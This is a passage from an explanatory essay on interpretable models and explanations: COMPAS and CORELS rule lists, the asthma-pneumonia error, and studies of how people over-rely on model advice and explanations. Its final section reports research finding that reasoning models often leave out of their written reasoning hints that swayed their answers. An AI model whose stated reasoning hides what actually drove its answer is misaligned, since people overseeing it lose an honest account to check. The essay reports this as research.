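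A 22-year-old man with two prior offences gets the prediction "arrest", and he can see that it would be "no arrest" if he were 24. He can also check his age and record for mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

The program that found the list, CORELS, searches for the rules that minimise

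share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.005, the program adds a rule only if that lowers the error by at least half a percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so it uses mathematical bounds to discard large groups of lists at once. It can then prove that no other list does better on this objective, which took less than a minute on the Florida data.

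*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports an average accuracy of 0.665 for CORELS and 0.660 for COMPAS across ten test sets. The difference is much smaller than the variation between test sets, so the two were about equally accurate, and both were wrong about a third of the time.

The comparison somewhat favours the rules because CORELS learned them from the same county's records, while experts had designed COMPAS for general use. It also reduces COMPAS's ten-point score to a yes or no, which discards information that a judge might use. Even so, COMPAS was not visibly more accurate than the rules, though it used 130 factors and required a licence fee.

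CORELS and COMPAS both wrongly predicted reoffending much more often for black defendants than for white ones, so readability didn't make the CORELS rules fair. But anyone can see which of those rules are responsible and argue about them.

### Asthma and pneumonia

A readable model can also expose an error that a test score can't. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could identify pneumonia patients at low risk of dying, who could safely be treated at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tried a system that learned readable rules, and one rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

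*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains how this happened. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. The pattern was real, but using it to decide whom to admit would have sent some of the most vulnerable patients home. Testing the model on held-out patients wouldn't have revealed the fault, because those with asthma had received the same intensive care.

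The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it, but rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what similar errors might remain. They chose logistic regression even though it was less accurate.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the pneumonia datasets with a more flexible kind of readable model. It computes

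log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature changes the risk, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid that does the same for a pair of features. A doctor can read the values off the graphs and add them up to get the prediction. Adding one point to the log odds multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The pneumonia model had 46 curves and 10 grids.

It had learned that asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain all lower the risk. The researchers suspected that patients with lung disease or past chest pain, like those with asthma, may do better because they get faster and more aggressive treatment. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers believe that the 1990s neural network had also learned such patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed, because the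 rule-based system had produced no rules about them.

A doctor can repair the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. But the records contain few patients with asthma who went without intensive treatment, so someone has to judge how high their risk would be without it.

SHAP scores for a black box might well have also revealed the problem, by showing asthma pushing predictions down. Rudin herself says that even post hoc explanations would have revealed a similar fault in an X-ray classifier. The readable model's advantage is that its curves are the actual calculation, so a suspicious curve certainly reflects what the model does, and deleting that curve certainly removes its effect from the calculation.

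### Does readability cost accuracy?

Many researchers assume that using a readable model means losing accuracy. Krishna and colleagues justify post hoc explanations partly on the grounds that complex models are often more accurate, but in their own COMPAS experiment a logistic regression was 84% accurate, the same as the neural network they then explained. On their German loan data, the logistic regression was 74% accurate and the network 70%, although the test set had only 200 people.

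Caruana and colleagues compared AUCs on the pneumonia data and on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

| Model | Pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Curves and pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The model built from curves and pairs matched or beat the black boxes on both tasks. Logistic regression scored about 0.03 lower on the second, so whether a readable model can match a black box depends partly on which one a developer tries. Rudin cites a 2018 credit-scoring competition in which entrants had to build a black box and explain it. Readable models performed just as well, and one won a prize.

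She also offers a reason to expect this. When many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. This remains a hypothesis about any particular dataset. She acknowledges the drawback that a small change in the data may lead to a different model that is just as good.

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, found a related effect across 24 datasets. Models that made the same predictions could have substantially different attributions. Agreement was much lower between a tree-based model and a linear one than between two models of the same kind. Replacing a black box with an equally accurate readable model can therefore change the reasons for a prediction. The new reasons will be true of the readable model, but they won't explain why the black box gave a high risk score to someone who was refused bail, or what causes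 people to reoffend.

### Images, text and cost

Most of this evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, whereas a rule about a single pixel in an image would explain nothing. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, it compares the head, throat and feathers with those of known sparrows and adds up the weighted similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from, though harder to train. But a deep network still calculates the similarities, so a reader can see which patches are treated as alike but not why.

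The performance gap between readable and black-box models is much wider for language. Schwarzschild and colleagues note the objection that insisting on readable models may sacrifice too much performance compared with large general-purpose models. Nobody has built a readable model that can do what a current language model does, so Rudin's case is much stronger for bail, credit and hospital records than for free text.

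Readable models also take more work to build. Finding the best short rule list is computationally hard, experts have to help define what counts as readable in their field, and many organisations have no one trained to build such models. Rudin replies that in high-stakes decisions, the extra analyst time is worth spending to avoid a flawed model.

Rudin sees a bigger obstacle in the business model. A company can't easily charge for three rules that anyone can copy. COMPAS appears, from its documentation, to be simple enough to read, and is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. Her milder proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. That would at least show how much accuracy, if any, a readable model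 would lose in each case, which can't be determined by general argument.

### Can people read readable models?

Three rules are easy to follow, but the model for predicting returns to hospital had 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues looked at just three patients and the six terms that added most to each one's risk. For one patient, these were mainly the number of previous hospital stays, and for another, a series of cancer drugs. This looks much like a SHAP explanation, except that the terms add up to the model's real calculation, with no baseline or neighbourhood to choose. A dangerous term that matters to few patients could still go unnoticed among thousands.

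Even a clear curve needs an expert to interpret it. The hospitals had coded normal heart rates as zero, so the pneumonia data contained no patients with a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The model's curve was flat across that range, which a reader could mistake for a finding about healthy hearts.

Short models can also mislead. In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which Krishna and colleagues cite, people given a supposedly readable model became worse at noticing and correcting its mistakes.

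## What clinicians and other users do with explanations

Even a faithful explanation can lead to a bad decision, because someone has to interpret it and decide whether to follow the model's advice. An explanation is useful for decisions if it helps people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, but it may instead make them accept more of both.

### Overreliance in numbers

Overreliance means following advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right about 80 of them. Here are four ways a user might respond:

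| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Explanation improves judgement | 75 | 5 | 90 |
| Explanation only raises acceptance | 75 | 15 | 80 |
| Explanation only lowers acceptance | 65 | 5 | 80 |

Three of the rows have the same accuracy, so accuracy alone can hide a large change in how people treat wrong advice. In general,

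change in accuracy = p × Δa − (1 − p) × Δb

where p is the share of advice that is right, Δa is the rise in acceptance of right advice, and Δb is the rise in acceptance of wrong advice. In the third row, Δa is 5/80 and Δb is 5/20, and the two effects cancel out. If the model were right 95% of the time, the same changes would raise accuracy by almost five percentage points, even though the user now accepts three-quarters of the wrong advice instead of half. An experiment with a very accurate model can therefore make any persuasive explanation look helpful.

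### Apartment prices and visible formulas

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) provides the evidence that a readable model can make people worse at correcting its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether people could see its formula. The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions.

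People who saw the short formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, although following it would have made them more accurate.

To test whether people could catch a large error, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, so the prediction was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

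In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. The researchers then measured how far the model's prediction m moved each person from a first estimate u₁ to a final one u₂:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Someone who raises an estimate from $1.0 million to $1.2 million after seeing a prediction of $1.4 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the short visible formula and the eight-feature black box. This time, seeing the formula didn't make people worse at correcting the large error.

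The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the last experiment, they showed a random half of the participants a message pointing out the unusual number of bathrooms. Seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the error if they hadn't been shown the message, but made no significant difference if they had. The evidence for a warning is stronger than the third experiment's evidence for writing down an estimate first, because the researchers assigned the warning at random. All four experiments used laypeople and one simple pricing task, and they tested readable models, not methods such as SHAP.

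### When people and the AI are equally good

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in earlier studies that had found explanations helpful, the AI alone was more accurate than people who had its advice and explanations. For example, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with a model's predictions and explanations, but the model alone reached 87%. The same was true of the anaesthetists who used Prescience. People in such studies can improve just by agreeing with the AI more often.

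The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. On the reviews, participants earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

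| Beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People shown the AI's answer and its confidence | 89% |
| People also shown the words LIME found most influential | 88% |

On all three tasks, people with the AI's advice did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve performance on any task, even when one of the researchers wrote them.

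The averages hid opposite effects, as in the third row of the example above. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, people shown an explanation were about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI made most of its mistakes there on reviews that people found easy, so they may have learned to ignore it.

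The researchers also tried an adaptive explanation, which highlighted evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then followed doubtful advice less often, but they did not become significantly more accurate; doubting the AI helps only if the person can find the right answer without it.

### Data scientists and scrambled charts

Data scientists know far more about models than the participants in those experiments, and they use explanations to find a model's faults before anyone relies on it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each used either SHAP or a readable model made of curves, like the one for pneumonia.

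The task included six common problems. For instance, the researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the predicted chance of a high income jump at 38. One participant said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only four people noticed the problem, and only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category. The average participant found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

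The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had taken in some of what the charts showed. But they did not rate the model as significantly less ready for use, and few people in either group mentioned suspicion. Overall, about two-thirds of participants rated the model's readiness above neutral.

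Users of the readable model read its charts more accurately than SHAP users did, and were more sceptical of the model when the charts were scrambled. This supports readable models, although the experiment compared two software packages with different charts. Many participants relied on intuition or past experience when deciding whether the model was ready, as practitioners did when choosing between conflicting explanations.

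### Less faithful for some groups

An explanation method can be accurate on average but much less accurate for one group of people. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this using fidelity, the share of a black box's predictions that a simple surrogate reproduces. They looked for the group whose fidelity fell furthest below the average:

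Δ = max over groups of (overall fidelity − group fidelity)

Here are the results for LIME explaining neural networks, in percentage points:

| Prediction | Groups compared | Worst group's shortfall from the average | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 | 1.4 |
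| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The problem was serious in two datasets and small in the others. The worse explanations don't always go to the smaller group. In the income data, the worst group fell below the overall average by a third of the gap between the groups, so it must have made up about two-thirds of the people.

SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, because its scores add up to the model's output for every person. But people usually see only the few largest scores, and gaps appeared when the researchers limited the number of features.

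These gaps can mislead anyone who audits a model through its explanations. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that a surrogate misstates the difference between two groups' approval rates by exactly the difference between its average errors for the two groups. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of men and 50% of women. If the surrogate matches the approval rate for men but overstates the rate for women by ten percentage points, it approves 60% of both. An auditor who examined only the surrogate would conclude that the lender treated men and women alike.

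Giving more weight to cases that the surrogate got wrong reduced the gaps in some datasets but didn't remove them. The researchers also found, though only in a simulation, that larger gaps could make decisions less accurate for some groups. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* (2023) found that when a system for assessing surgeons' skill judged needle handling, its explanations were less reliable for surgeons operating on larger prostates.

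Equal faithfulness may not be enough either. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that people in every group must also be equally able to understand an explanation and act on it.

### Ghassemi's case for measuring decisions

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of Balagopalan's co-authors, has disputed the common argument that explanations would give health workers justified trust in AI (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*). In 2022 she told MIT News that better explanation methods weren't enough. She wanted more research on how to present information so that decision-makers understand it, and more regulation to ensure responsible use. She said a developer can't simply build an attractive dashboard and assume that people will perform better: "You need to have measurable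 improvements in action."

By that standard, a hospital should compare the decisions its staff make with and without an explanation, including in cases where the model is wrong. Most of the evidence available in 2022 came from studies of online workers and data scientists, so it was unclear whether clinicians would do better in their own field.

### Hospital clinicians and a biased model

Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding, Jenna Wiens and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in December 2023. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states judged written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

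Each clinician judged two cases without AI, then six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a standard model and three with those from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly chose 226 clinicians to see a heat map over the X-ray with each set of predictions, and the other 231 saw only the predictions.

Each clinician encountered one of three biases, which the trial's registration describes in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*. The model always gave a high probability of:

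- pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older
- heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or higher
- COPD if the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray

Its predictions for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and it changed as follows:

| Advice | Change in percentage points (95% interval) | Resulting accuracy |
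|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | About 76% |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | About 77% |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | About 62% |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) | About 64% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by several times as much as the standard model raised it. Accuracy was averaged over three diagnoses, and the model was biased on only one of them. If accuracy on the other two stayed the same, it must have fallen by about 34 points on the biased one. The Hospitalist reports that the clinicians mainly lost specificity, meaning they more often diagnosed a disease the patient didn't have.

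With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, but the 95% interval for this difference ran from −2.7 to 7.2. The heat maps may have done nothing, or they may have recovered more than half of the loss. Clinicians relied too heavily on the biased predictions whether or not they saw an explanation, and there was no sign that the heat maps made this worse. If the heat maps had led people to accept advice regardless of its quality, accuracy with the biased model should have fallen further.

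### Why the heat maps didn't expose the bias

The researchers had expected the maps to help. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the maps were meant to be obvious, because the biased model focused entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease. For patients aged 80 or older, the map highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. For heavier patients, it highlighted body fat, as Sjoding explained in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

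Such a heat map shows only which areas the model used. To benefit from it, a clinician had to notice that the bones were highlighted, realise that the model was using them to estimate age, and conclude that it would diagnose pneumonia in almost any old person. Even a clinician who understood this might not have rejected the prediction, because age is a real risk factor for pneumonia. The 200 people who judged dog-breed classifiers had similar trouble turning a heat map into a reason to reject a model.

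The study was a web survey, and its participants were younger than average for their professions. Each clinician saw the biased model on only three cases, so they had little chance to recognise a pattern. In a hospital, they would see more cases but have less time for each.

The results are directly relevant to regulation. The University of Michigan says the US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make their models' logic transparent so that clinicians could review it. Axios reported that federal regulators had announced further transparency rules a week before the study appeared. Jabbour recommended that researchers test models for bias before hospitals use them. Such testing doesn't depend on clinicians noticing the fault.

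### Where explanations did help

Some medical studies have found that explanations help. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), explanations made diagnoses more accurate, but participants saw only correct advice. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people accept it more often also raises accuracy, so this design can't detect overreliance.

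*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions in sequence:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 82.5% |
| With the AI's prediction | 87.7% |
| With the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map | 88.5% |

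The last step was not statistically significant. Because the map came last, even this small gain might partly reflect practice.

Another of the eight studies compared three kinds of explanation among 118 people. Generated counterfactual images scored higher than LIME and another heat-map method for understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants weren't medical experts, and higher trust is good only if the model's advice is reliable.

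In a 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone. It tended to do better than either when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate. Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference.

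This fits the results for individual tasks. Explanations seem to help most when the model's advice is usually right, but then simply telling people to follow the model might work as well. To reject wrong advice, people need an independent way to recognise it. Readers of the book reviews could judge most of them unaided, and the students in the husky experiment could see the snow for themselves. Clinicians deciding why a patient can't breathe have no such easy way to check the model's advice.

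### Explanations written by language models

Language models can turn a list of attribution scores into ordinary sentences. For a forecast of household electricity use, SHAP might output "lag_1: +0.23", which a language model could rewrite as "high use last week pushes the forecast up".

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, tested what makes such explanations good. They had three language models write 660 explanations of electricity forecasts, using different instructions and four forecasting models. Some explanations drew on SHAP or LIME scores. Others used only the forecast, the input values and the forecasting model's past accuracy. Two language models then graded the explanations from 1 to 5. These are the average grades, leaving out the one forecasting model that had no SHAP or LIME scores:

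| Information supplied | Clarity for lay users | Usefulness to experts | Overall helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 |
| LIME scores | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| No attribution scores | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 |

Only the difference in usefulness to experts was significant, and it was small. Explanations written without any attribution scores seemed just as clear and helpful as the rest. General knowledge is enough to write that electricity use rises in cold weeks, whether or not the forecasting model relied on the season. The choice of language model affected the grades far more than the choice of attribution method did.

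Only language models evaluated these explanations, and they tend to favour certain kinds of text, such as longer answers. The experiment also used older models, including GPT-4o. Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found stories based on SHAP scores convincing, but the experiments with beer reviews and apartment prices show why being convincing isn't enough. If a score is misleading, turning it into a fluent story doesn't correct it.

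Users can also ask a language model to explain its own answer. The model writes the explanation as it does any other text, by predicting likely words, and the explanation is not guaranteed to match the computation that produced the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured how often such accounts leave out something that mattered. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so a complete account should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%.

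These models are now well behind the best available, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones. The test also covers only influences that the researchers planted. But the method works on any model without access to its internals. A user who suspects that a detail in a question swayed the answer can remove the detail, ask again several times, and compare the answers with the reasons the model gave.
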